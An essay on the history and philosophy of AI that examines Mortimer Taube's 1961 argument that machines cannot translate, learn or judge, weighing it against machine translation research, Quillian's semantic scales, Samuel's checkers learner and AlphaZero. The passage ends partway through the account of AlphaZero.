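# Mortimer Taube's argument that meaning and thought cannot be mechanized

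## Taube's 1961 book and its central argument

Mortimer Taube (1910–1965) was an American philosopher and librarian who helped found information retrieval, the study of how to store documents so that people can find them again. In his 136-page book *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), he attacked the belief that computers could, or one day would, translate languages, learn or make decisions as people do. He argued, roughly, that a machine can do only what people can turn into formal rules, and that nobody can turn meaning, learning or judgment into such rules.

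### Taube's work on retrieval

Taube took a doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley in 1935 and a certificate in librarianship a year later, according to Kent State University's *Mortimer Taube*. He joined the Library of Congress in 1944 and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949. In 1952 he left to run his own company, Documentation Incorporated, which sold information services to clients such as NASA and the US Air Force. The company had to deal with a large volume of scientific reports from government laboratories. Vieira and Karpinski (2024) note in *Mortimer Taube and his legacy* that in 1947 a cataloguer needed two hours and twenty minutes on average to describe a single title.

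Taube's answer was coordinate indexing. An indexer reads each document, gives it a number, and writes that number on a separate card for every term that describes the document. Suppose the card for "rotor" carries the numbers 3, 17 and 42, and the card for "noise" carries 17, 42 and 88. Someone who wants reports on rotor noise looks for the numbers that appear on both cards:

{3, 17, 42} ∩ {17, 42, 88} = {17, 42}

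Taube and his colleague Irma Wachtel traced the logic of the method to the algebra of George Boole and Ernst Schröder. Garfield reminded the method's enthusiasts in *Code Design for Document Card Systems* that the idea of matching term cards was older than Taube's version, but Taube made it a working tool. The National Security Agency's library had indexed more than 70,000 documents this way by the time Sanford and Theriault described its index in *Problems in the Application of Uniterm Coordinate Indexing*.

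The method suits machines well, and Taube wanted machines to do it. In the conference paper *The Comac*, he imagined a collection of a million documents, each with 20 terms from a vocabulary of 10,000. An experimental IBM scanner read 1,000 cards a minute. With one card per document, it would need about sixteen and a half hours to answer one question because it had to check every document. If document numbers are filed by term, a machine has only two lists to compare. The average list holds 20 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2,000 numbers. Taube's proposed device, the Comac, would fit 37 numbers on a punched card, so a list would fill about 54 cards. He estimated that a search would take three to five minutes. IBM later produced a commercial version.

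Every step in that search compares numbers. The Comac would work just as well if the cards had nonsense words instead of "rotor" and "noise". A person still has to read document 17 and decide that it is about noise.

Vieira and Karpinski report that Taube hoped to develop a single method for searching by association but never managed it. The letterhead of a 1955 company report, *Application of the Uniterm System and the Association of Ideas*, advertised "Association of Ideas Machines". He came to see searching by association as a search for ideas, and therefore for meaning, whereas the machines commonly searched for documents. The 1961 book may have originated here, though that is a guess.

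### What the book covers

Taube's table of contents begins with an introduction on mechanization and formalization and a chapter on possibility as a guide to research. The remaining chapters cover mechanical translation (the period's term for translation by computer), learning-machines, the claims of linguistic analysis, man-machine relations, those relations in defense systems, and meaning as a continuum, with an addendum called "On Scientific Aberrations". Taube was answering ambitious claims that people made in earnest. Herbert Simon, co-author of a program called the General Problem Solver, announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and create", words that the blog post *gps vs atp* (2017) takes from a textbook by Peter Norvig. Garvey (2021), in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*, treats Taube's attack on that program as typical of his criticism. McCarthy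 (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed to write everyday statements in a formal language and have a program draw conclusions from them. Yngve (1964) recalled that early workers on translation hoped to convey at least the rough meaning of a foreign text by having a machine look up its words one at a time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, another critic, wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that early successes had persuaded people that a program could capture the information processing behind any cognitive performance.

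Taube objected in part to the standard of evidence behind the argument that a thinking machine is a sound research goal because nothing shows it to be impossible. Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, quotes his view that once reputable scientists accept explanations merely because they could be true, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition" (pp. 46–47). If Taube is right, the builders of thinking machines should give their funders some positive evidence. This objection does not show that the builders will fail, and for that Taube needed his argument about formalization.

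### The argument in steps

A *formal system* is a set of symbols with explicit rules for combining and transforming them, which one can follow without knowing what the symbols mean. Matching numbers on index cards is a small example. *Formalization* means restating an activity, such as translating or proving, as operations in a formal system. *Mechanization* means having a machine carry the activity out. With these terms, a reconstruction of Taube's central argument runs as follows:

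1. A machine can carry out an activity only if the activity is formalized.
2. Grasping meaning, learning and judging cannot be formalized.
3. Therefore no machine can carry them out.

The information scientist G. Jahoda, one of the book's first reviewers, reported an argument of this form in *Machine Translation* (1962). Jahoda explains "formalize" as "to express in terms of rules" and says Taube found that attempts to formalize language and learning had failed and would probably keep failing, and so concluded that neither can be mechanized. Jahoda adds that this implies the same for abstracting and indexing. Jahoda's summary does not mention judgment, which is added here in keeping with the book's concern with machines that make decisions.

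Taube's first premise is that a machine can carry out only what can be formalized. His second is that meaning, learning and judgment cannot be formalized. It follows that a machine cannot carry them out. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

In Jahoda's summary, however, the premise is weaker than the conclusion. The premise that people have tried to formalize language and will probably not succeed is a forecast from past failures, so it supports only the conclusion that machines will probably not translate. To conclude that machine translation is "not possible", Taube needed a reason why every attempt at formalization must fail, and he looked for one in the philosophy of language. Bardi names Wittgenstein, Quine, Tarski, Bar-Hillel and Chomsky among the authors whose problems the book takes up. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem is separate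 from these three steps. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with explicit rules and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, which limits what one such system can prove. Taube's second premise is about activities that, in his view, do not fit into a formal system at all.

The first premise cannot hold for machines in general, since a windmill grinds corn although nobody has restated grinding in symbols. It is much more plausible for work on symbols. A punched-card machine responds only to a hole in a certain column, so whatever the word "rotor" means has to reach the machine as a pattern of holes, along with instructions for handling the pattern. Mathematics fits the premise too. Logicians had to restate proof as the manipulation of formulas before programmers could begin on what Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, describes as the use of computers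 to find proofs or help people find them.

### Two readings of "formalized"

"Formalized" can mean two things in this argument. In indexing, for example, a company might want a machine to decide whether a new report belongs under "noise".

One way is to write *task rules*, which state explicitly how to do the task. A librarian might propose listing a report under "noise" if it contains the word "decibel". That rule will miss reports on noise that never use the word and wrongly include reports on hearing aids that do. The librarian can add exceptions, and then exceptions to the exceptions, and may well conclude after a year that nobody can write down what makes a report count as being about noise.

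The other way is to give a computer 1,000 reports that librarians have already indexed, 50 of them under "noise", and have it count words. If "decibel" occurs in 40 of those 50 and in 19 of the other 950, the odds that a report containing it belongs under "noise" are 40 to 19, or about two to one. The program does the same for thousands of other words, combines the figures by a fixed formula and lists the report under "noise" if the combined odds are high enough. Counting, dividing and comparing are *machine steps*, the elementary operations that a computer executes, and they are entirely formal, even though nobody has stated a rule about noise.

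A defender of Taube could object that the table of odds is itself a rule for the task, written by the computer instead of the librarian. One can use the word "rule" that way, but then "x is formalizable" means that some program or table does x, whether or not any person could have written it. The objection therefore adopts the reading on which machine steps are enough, and a librarian's failed year is little evidence that no such program or table exists.

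Both premises have to use the same reading, and on either reading one of them becomes hard to defend:

- If "formalized" means that someone has stated task rules, the second premise draws real support from the failures Taube pointed to. The first premise then says that a machine can never do a job unless a person has first spelled out how to do it. That is a claim about what programs can achieve, and a program that succeeds by counting would refute it.
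- If "formalized" means that a sequence of machine steps does the job, the first premise is safe, since a digital computer does nothing except execute such steps. The second premise then says that no sequence of elementary operations, of any length and however anyone arrives at it, could do what a translator or a learner does. Failure to write the rules by hand comes nowhere near showing this.

The argument looks strongest if the first premise refers to the steps a machine follows and the second to the rules of a task. Both premises are then plausible, but the conclusion no longer follows. Even if every machine works by formal steps and nobody can state the rules of translation, a machine might still be able to translate.

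It is hard to say how far Taube himself relied on this shift, but a review of his earlier work suggests that he tended to draw conclusions about a machine's uses from its internal workings. In a 1959 collection, he had argued that computers and retrieval devices follow different logics, because the propositional calculus (the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not") describes a computer's circuits, while retrieval needs an algebra of classes. He concluded that the concept of a universal machine is "in essence contradictory". Rogers (1960), in *Storing and Retrieving Information*, found the paper fascinating but its reasoning incomplete, and saw no valid reason why the logic that describes the circuits should also have to describe what people use the computer for. The same reply can be made to the 1961 argument, because the fact that a machine's internal steps are formal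 does not settle what kind of task those steps can add up to.

### The first reviews

Rogers had praised Taube's prose for "brilliant clarity" but regretted the occasionally excessive polemical zeal of the older volumes. The new book has more of both. In its addendum, Taube asks how sharp the line is between respectable science and its pseudo-scientific fringe, and mentions alchemy, phrenology and astrology (pp. 122–123). In the preface, which Bardi quotes, he compares himself to critics of art and religion and predicts that critics of science will "be pilloried and what is worse, disregarded" (p. V).

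Jahoda, reviewing the book in *College and Research Libraries* in September 1962, found it interesting and often amusing but doubted that Taube had the detachment a critic needs. He thought Taube seemed to sense this himself, since Taube admits in the introduction that the argument is at times devious and hard to follow, and explains that "if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound." Jahoda also observed that, on an unsophisticated reading, the book reassures librarians that computers will not take their jobs. He did not mention that Taube had a commercial interest: his company depended on a system in which people judge what documents are about and machines match the numbers. These are reasons to check Taube's account of his opponents' work against what they wrote, but they do not bear on whether his premises are true.

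Saul Cass and C. D. Gull (1962) reviewed the book in *American Documentation*, a journal Taube had once edited, under the title *Computers and common sense*. Gull had ties to Taube, having worked for Documentation Incorporated and written with him one of the early papers on coordinate indexing. As for the prediction in the preface, Garvey found sixty years later that the book had been "mostly forgotten".

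## Why Taube held that meaning cannot be formalized

According to Jahoda, Taube argued that a machine can translate language A into language B only if the passage from one to the other is formal. This requires that both languages break up into formal elements and that each element of A correspond to exactly one element of B. Taube denied that either condition holds.

### Matching elements

Taube was right that words in different languages do not correspond one to one. English has one verb, "know", where French has *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places. But this does not show that a machine cannot translate, because translation does not require such a correspondence. A program has to produce an acceptable French sentence for each English sentence in its context. It can translate "know" as *savoir* in one sentence and *connaître* in another if the text contains some clue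 to the choice.

A strict correspondence would instead let one turn a translation back into the original without loss. Kay (1973), in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages*, proposed such a scheme for Russian, which would replace every word, prefix and suffix with its own English-looking counterpart and leave the Russian grammar alone. Readers would have to learn the resulting Anglo-Russian, though in much less time than Russian itself. Kay pointed out that no other kind of translation lets one reconstruct the original exactly. Human translators do not meet this standard, which Taube set for machines, since nobody can tell from an English "you" whether the French had *tu* or *vous*.

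Engineers had also stopped assuming the correspondence before Taube's book came out. *Implications of Mechanical Translation Research* (Yngve, 1964), first published in 1957, describes a method with three steps. One routine analyses the grammar of the incoming sentence, a "structure changer" turns the analysis into the structure of an English sentence, and a last routine writes the sentence out. The method needs a structure changer because the structures of two languages do not match one to one. Yngve's example is an Arabic sentence that can be translated as "The town pleases the boy" or, more naturally, as "The boy likes the town". A rule can swap the subject and object to produce the more natural version. His group's Arabic program handled only a greatly restricted vocabulary, so it shows that a program can translate without the correspondence, but it provides very little evidence about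 real texts.

That leaves Taube's denial that languages break up into formal elements at all. Letters and words are formal elements in an obvious sense, so he presumably meant elements that carry the meaning with them. The formal linguistics of the day, to which he devoted a chapter, did not offer any. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on mechanical translation since its early years. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, calls a way of determining sentence structure formal if it depends only on the shape and order of the elements. In his own system each word gets a category, and neighbouring categories cancel. Give "John" the category n, for a name, and "sleeps" the category n\s, for something that makes a sentence when a name stands to its left. Then

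n, n\s → s

and "John sleeps" is a sentence. The calculation would run in the same way if "sleeps" meant "eats". Bar-Hillel also conceded that grammars of this kind would need so many rules to describe a natural language that they would defeat their practical purpose. He had more hope for the transformational grammars of Noam Chomsky.

Nor did Bar-Hillel think that grammar was all there is to language. He had constructed his best-known example to show what grammar leaves out.

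### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, made up a passage in which a little boy called John looks for his lost toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, every reader picks the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

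The usual proposal for resolving ambiguity was to look at the neighbouring words. Warren Weaver, the science administrator whose 1949 memorandum launched the field of machine translation, had relied on a logical structure that all languages supposedly share and on context to settle ambiguities (Hirst 2013). He thought that anyone who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could decide what it meant. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers and that Weaver had simply assumed it was also true of machines. A reader of the story about John knows that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen and smaller than a playpen, although this is not stated in the story.

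Colleagues asked why one could not give the machine this knowledge too. Bar-Hillel answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might draw the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the right circumstances.

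This is a good argument that the job was very hard in 1960, but a poor one that no "imaginable" program could do it. The endless facts about chairs are no obstacle, since a program that can compare two numbers can derive them all. The fact about size that the example depends on is also easy to formalize. Suppose a table of typical lengths gives a toy box 40 centimetres, a writing pen 14 and a playpen 120. A program with the rule that a thing fits only inside something larger will reject the writing pen and accept the playpen. But nobody could supply all the other tables, or a way to tell when each one matters. The example still helps Taube less than it seems to, because Bar-Hillel attributed the difficulty to missing knowledge, which consists largely of facts that one can state, while Taube attributed it to meaning itself.

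Bar-Hillel admitted that such sentences may be rare, and that a scientific article might not contain one. But a translation service that wants to match a qualified translator will still have to employ an editor to catch them. He also warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguities that a program removes. If a program settles sixteen of the twenty words in a Russian sentence and leaves three renderings for each of the other four, it has cut tens of thousands of possible versions to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining ambiguities to take many times the effort, with a few percent that no one could resolve. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) counted himself in a growing minority to whom it seemed "quite certain" that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators.

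### Masterman's reply

Bar-Hillel's argument first circulated in a February 1959 report, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman, of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, answered it that May. Masterman (1959), in *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, complains that the example is a trick. She reports that English speakers do not understand "The box was in the pen" when they hear it, and says it reverses what people normally say, which is that the pen is in the box. She would accept only a counterexample that came from a real text, with at least a page of context, and that people could translate.

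She then wrote a longer passage around the sentence, in the form of a psychiatrist's lecture to parents. A mother who is afraid of tripping over her son's box puts it in the play-pen. The boy finds it there, decides that things go in the pen, and adds the inkstand and the living-room cushions. Masterman's program would begin by listing the most frequent words and phrases in the passage, among them "play-pen" and "in the pen". Once it had translated "in the pen" correctly, it would use the same translation throughout. Her advice was to "turn your machine not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist."

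This is a weak answer to Bar-Hillel. Masterman wrote the passage herself and included the word "play-pen", the clue that his story leaves out. Her rule would also fail if the boy's mother complained, later in the lecture, that there was no ink left in the pen.

Masterman traced the disagreement to different starting points. In her account, Bar-Hillel, like the logician Rudolf Carnap before him, started with a calculus and looked at how much of a language fits into it. She preferred a view she took from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, which starts with language as people use it, takes the contexts of words as the basic units, and looks for whatever structure is there. Taube also thought that language does not fit into a calculus, yet Masterman concluded that machines could translate, and her group was trying out the idea on punched cards. So one could share Taube's doubts about calculi and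 still expect a machine to translate by comparing contexts.

### Meaning as a continuum

Taube thought that no choice of formal elements could capture the meaning of a sentence. His deeper reason, Bardi reports, was that he took meaning to form a continuum, which neither numbers nor units of logic can fully express. Taube explained this with the sentence "this stone is grey" (pp. 116–117), using the vocabulary of Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician and philosopher who held that the world consists of momentary events rather than lasting things.

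In Whitehead's terms, an event "prehends" something when it takes account of it, with or without consciousness. In a positive prehension the thing enters the experience and contributes to it, while in a negative prehension it is excluded, though its exclusion still affects the experience. Someone who finds a stone grey takes in the greyness and excludes white, brown and black. For Taube, what the stone is not is part of the meaning of "the stone is grey". He wrote of a "penumbra of relevant meanings", and the range of things the stone might have been, like a penumbra, has no sharp edge. A sculptor who says that the stone is grey may be ruling out the white marble he ordered, and a climber may be ruling out wet black rock.

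Logicians keep the proposition, which is true or false, and drop the penumbra around it. Taube charged that formalists then take as "the sole reality the result of an abstraction from a concrete process." He wrote that experience is "primarily aesthetic, an affair of feeling and not logic."

The charge is sound against anyone who holds that a sentence's meaning is nothing but its logical form, but not against a programmer who makes no such claim. An astronomer can treat a planet as a point and predict its position correctly without believing that planets have no size. Taube drew the inference from prehensions to the limits of machines himself, since Whitehead drew no conclusion about computers. Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Computer Science* notes that Whitehead had no exposure to the ideas that governed computing from the 1940s on, so anyone who applies his philosophy to it has to reconstruct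 what he would have thought.

### Quillian's scales

A year after Taube's book, Ross Quillian of MIT accepted that meaning is continuous and proposed to put it into a computer. In *A Revised Design for an Understanding Machine*, Quillian (1962) agrees with the critics that a machine cannot translate well without something like understanding. The words "loan", "salary" and "fee" all suggest that a nearby "bank" is the kind that holds money. They all refer to money, but no shared spelling or grammar distinguishes them from other words. A machine can use the clue only if it stores meanings in a form that shows what they have in common.

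Quillian's thesis is that all human meaning consists of measurements on mental standards. Someone who notes that the water in a pool is at 68 degrees is comparing it with a scale, and so is someone who notes that a swimmer's stroke is awkward, though that scale is private and less steady. Each scale is a continuum, and the meaning of a word is a set of readings on basic scales. Quillian guessed that 50 to 100 scales would be enough, much as chemists describe every compound with about a hundred elements. The meaning of "yellow", for example, consists of readings on the scales of hue, brightness and saturation. A reading can also cover a range instead of a point, as "below freezing" does on the temperature scale.

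In Quillian's dictionary, the entry for "grey", the colour of Taube's stone, would mark the low end of saturation, the middle of brightness and the whole range of hue. This entry excludes white, black and red, so it represents part of what the stone is not without listing it separately. The sculptor's marble is harder to represent because the dictionary holds the meanings of words in isolation, and Quillian set aside the question of how those meanings change when people combine words.

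The thesis is also hard to test. One can always say that a visitor recognizes a Van Gogh by comparing it with a Van Gogh standard, and Quillian admitted that measurements might express some meanings only "in a trivial manner". The thesis is substantive only if a few scales are enough, and by 1962 he had coded only scattered words. Still, his design makes it hard to treat continuity as the obstacle to formalizing meaning.

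### Can a machine handle a continuum?

Taube must assume that a machine working with separate symbols cannot deal with continuous quantities if he is to get from a continuum to the impossibility of mechanization. That assumption is false as it stands. A machine can divide a scale from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal steps, number them with n binary digits, and record each reading as the middle of the step it falls in. The error is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 1/2,048 with ten digits and less than one in two million with twenty. Digital recordings treat sound in much this way. People do not make infinitely fine distinctions either, and Quillian gave each scale only as many points as the person using it can tell apart. Once the steps are finer than that, rounding loses nothing the person could have noticed.

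A translator who reads "this stone is grey" has to choose from a finite number of French sentences of reasonable length, and nearly all the contrasts in the penumbra make no difference to the choice. This is true even if, as a defender of Taube might argue, the difficulty is the number of contrasts rather than their fineness, because the penumbra has no boundary and no finite list of scales will cover it. The translator also never receives the penumbra from the author. The translator receives a row of letters, as formal as anything in a computer, and supplies the rest from a knowledge of stones and of people who talk about them. This leaves Bar-Hillel's question of whether a machine can acquire a good enough substitute for that knowledge.

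Approximation cannot settle whether feeling is part of meaning. A disc can reproduce a symphony to any degree of accuracy without hearing it. If Taube's claim is that grasping a meaning consists in having a certain experience, numerical accuracy is irrelevant. But then a machine might produce excellent French without grasping anything, so the argument no longer shows that machines cannot translate.

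### The ALPAC report

The translating machines of the 1960s bore out Taube's pessimism. He died in 1965, a year before the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the US agencies that funded the research. ALPAC (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". People who read unedited machine translations in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

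The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", the literal meaning of the parts of the Russian name. Two listed "onion/bow" among the plants in the experiments, because the Russian word can mean either, although its neighbours in the list were peas and pine. One rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". These errors illustrate Taube's argument well, because they show what happens when a machine matches elements.

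The committee's reasons were largely practical, however. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for contract translators, and there was no shortage of translators. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out, and it quoted Yngve's conviction that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) criticizes the committee for comparing general systems, some still experimental, with a small 1954 demonstration built for a restricted set of sentences. He also objects that it considered only what US agencies needed from Russian texts. Even so, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

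Kay saw little improvement by 1973. In an informal trial he describes, editors correcting the output of a newer Air Force system completed about 400 words an hour, while people translating from scratch completed about 450. But Kay observed that the committee had not considered such machines "forever beyond the wit of man". The committee's findings support Taube's near-term forecast but neither strengthen nor weaken his claim of impossibility.

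### Translation learned from examples

The situation changed in the 1990s, when large bodies of language data became available, according to Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*. Researchers could now give a computer many sentences with their human translations and have it estimate which translations fit which contexts. Bar-Hillel had not expected much from statistical methods. His 1960 survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section against the "overestimation of statistics".

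The word-counting that could file reports under "noise" can also be tried on Bar-Hillel's example, again with invented figures. Suppose that in some collection "pen" means the writing tool twenty times as often as the enclosure. The words "in the" come before it in 2 percent of the writing cases and 40 percent of the enclosure cases, and "toy" occurs nearby in 1 percent of the writing cases and 10 percent of the enclosure cases. If the two clues are independent, the odds in favour of the enclosure in the story about John are

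1/20 × 40/2 × 10/1 = 10

or ten to one, although nobody has told the program how big a toy box is.

The same method would probably fail on another of Bar-Hillel's sentences, "The inkstand was in the pen", because "inkstand" strongly suggests the writing tool. To interpret "pen" correctly, a program has to take account of which thing is inside which. The neural networks behind current translation can do this. They represent each word by a long list of numbers that depends on the rest of the passage, and they are trained by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until they predict text well. The lists resemble Quillian's readings on scales, except that no one chose the scales and most of them have no name. Because "pen" gets a different list in every passage, the networks have no fixed elements of meaning, and so none that match one to one across languages.

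Today's leading language models translate ordinary prose fluently between the major languages, though they do worse in languages with little written material to learn from. They also correctly read "pen" as "playpen" in Bar-Hillel's example about John's box. Their success on that example proves little by itself, because it has been famous for decades and was surely in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could do this, and Taube was wrong that translation requires a one-to-one relation between elements.

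### Whether language models grasp meaning

A model may translate well without understanding the text, and people now disagree about this much more than about the quality of the translation. Those who deny that language models understand meaning argue that a model trained on text learns only how words go with other words, whereas meaning connects words with things in the world or with what a speaker intends. Someone who had learned from books that "grey" goes with ash, slate and rainclouds could complete many sentences correctly without ever having seen the colour.

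Defenders of language models reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and in the inferences people draw with it. A person blind from birth knows that grey lies between black and white, and it would be odd to say that this person does not understand the word "grey" at all. Defenders add that many models now learn from images as well as text. They also argue that if a model can work out which objects fit inside which, even when those objects did not appear together in its training data, it has learned something about the objects.

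Taube's view of experience puts him among those who deny that AI models grasp meaning, but for an unusual reason. Training on images partly answers the complaint that a model has no contact with things. It would not have satisfied Taube, because a camera only supplies more numbers, and he held that the meaning of "this stone is grey" includes a feeling of the stone in contrast to everything it is not. His argument therefore depends on whether a machine can have experiences.

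Whitehead's philosophy gives Taube less help in excluding computers than its vocabulary suggests, because Whitehead attributed prehensions to every event, including the events that make up a stone. Taube would have to add that a computer, like a stone, is a mere collection of such events with no unified experience of its own. Whitehead might well have agreed, but this claim does not follow from the continuity of meaning, and accepting it gives no reason to expect a computer's translations to be bad.

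## Learning and the example of chess

Chess tests Taube's argument more clearly than translation does, because nobody can dispute who won a game. Jahoda reports that Taube took computer chess as the classic example of machine learning and distinguished learning the rules from learning to play. Taube thought that people can formalize the rules, though he estimated that this would take 10¹²⁰ instructions for a forty-move game. He held that learning to play is not a formal process, so no machine can do it, and that by analogy the same is true of learning in general.

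The distinction itself is sound, because someone can know every rule of chess and still play badly. The rules permit a bishop to capture a protected knight, for example, but a player has to learn from experience or a teacher when that exchange is good.

### What the number 10¹²⁰ counts

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had reached the same number for a game of the same length, and Taube's figure probably comes from there. A player in a typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each. One move by each side therefore gives 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, or roughly 10³. Over forty such pairs of moves this becomes

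(10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰

Shannon counted variations, the different courses a whole game could take. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would also be impractical, since it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

Formalizing the rules takes little work, and neither number measures it. In Shannon's scheme, each square holds a number from −6 to 6 for the piece standing on it. To list a bishop's moves, the program repeatedly adds one to or subtracts one from each coordinate of its square until it reaches another piece or the edge of the board. Shannon called designing a machine that merely plays legal chess "trivial". For checkers, a simpler game, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) lists 1,100 instructions for the basic playing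 routine and about 6,800 for the whole program. A computer can repeat the same few instructions any number of times, so the number of possible games does not affect the length of the program.

Either Taube or his reviewer seems to have confused variations with instructions. The figure could make sense as the number of steps a machine would execute if it played out every possible game. But a machine would need to do that only to play perfectly, which no human player has ever done either.

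### Playing well without listing every game

Shannon wanted a machine that played "a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player", and he proposed to get it by estimating how good a position is. His illustrative formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and takes the difference between the two sides. If White has won a rook for a knight, has one more weak pawn than Black and has six more moves available, the score is

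5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1

in White's favour. The machine looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for it. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. White should choose the first.

Searching every line of play even three moves ahead for each side would mean examining about 10⁹ positions, so Shannon also proposed a selective search. The program would follow checks, captures and other forceful moves further than quiet ones, and would score a position only once the exchanges had finished. He pointed out that people play in a similar way. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master chose a move after considering 16 variations and 44 positions. The master played skilfully without examining all 10¹²⁰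 variations, so their number does not make skilful play impossible.

Taube had better reason to be unimpressed by the chess programs of his day. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus relates that in October 1960 the program Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that there was still no chess program that played much better than an advanced novice. No machine beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. It largely used the methods Shannon had described, with far more speed and an evaluation function that experts had helped tune.

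Taube could have accepted all this without giving up his claim about learning. Shannon himself said the chief weakness of his design was that "the machine will not learn by mistakes". Only a programmer could improve its play. Shannon suggested that a second program might change the numbers in the formula based on the results of past games, but the methods he had thought of did not seem very practical.

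### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, who worked at IBM, made that idea practical for checkers. The simpler of his two methods was to store positions with their scores. If the program looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings and endings well, but its middle game hardly improved.

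His other method adjusted the evaluation itself. The formula had 16 terms at a time, drawn from a list of 38, for such things as control of the centre or freedom to move. One version of the program, Alpha, changed its weights during play, while a second version, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. Samuel describes a cycle that ran as follows:

1. Alpha scores the position in front of it with the current formula and stores the result, say +4.
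2. On its next turn it looks several moves ahead and works back to a score for the new position, say +10. The difference, +6, suggests that the first score was too low.
3. Each term has a running correlation, which records how often its contribution had the same sign as the difference. The correlation moves towards +1 if the signs agree this time and towards −1 if they disagree, by 1/N of the distance. With N = 16, an agreement raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25.
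4. The program resets the weights from the correlations. A term whose correlation is three times another's gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, and a negative correlation reverses the term's sign.
5. The term with the lowest correlation gets a black mark. After eight such marks it goes to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaces it.

If Alpha won the game, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end.

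The method works because a score that comes from looking ahead is usually more reliable than one from the formula alone, so the program can correct the formula without a teacher. It still needs one fixed point. Samuel set the value of having more pieces than the opponent by hand and did not let the program change it, because the program would have learned to lose if the sign had been reversed.

Alpha played very badly at the start of a first series of 28 games. Amateurs who tried it after about 15 games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it seemed a better-than-average player. Its progress was erratic, however, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner, which is a standard exercise. Samuel then made the adjustments more cautious and ran a second series, in which Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6. After 13 or 14 of these games, the adjustments had shown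 that many terms had started with the wrong sign. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than the person who wrote its program. According to Dreyfus, the program later beat a former Connecticut champion, but in 1967 Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay the masters.

These results, published two years before Taube's book, count against the claim that learning to play cannot be mechanized. Samuel wrote exact rules for changing the weights, and a machine that followed them got better at checkers. In the terms used earlier, he supplied machine steps for learning but not the task rules for good checkers, which he did not know. He could not have written down the final weights, and some of his starting weights had the wrong sign.

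Taube's defenders can point out that Samuel chose the 38 terms himself, and that there was no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. Samuel also admitted that he had tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts seem to use. So one could still argue in 1961 that a person has to do the conceptual part of the learning and that the machine only does the arithmetic.

### AlphaZero

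AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017 and described in full a year later, removed that objection for chess. Its designers gave it the rules, a neural network and a search method, but no piece values, openings or human games. The network took a position as input and produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

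At first both outputs were random. AlphaZero then played against itself. Before each move it explored several hundred continuations, favouring those that the network rated as likely or promising, and this search usually found better moves than the network did alone. After the game, the training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided the next games. Much as in Samuel's program, looking ahead corrected a quick judgment, but nobody had to supply the terms.

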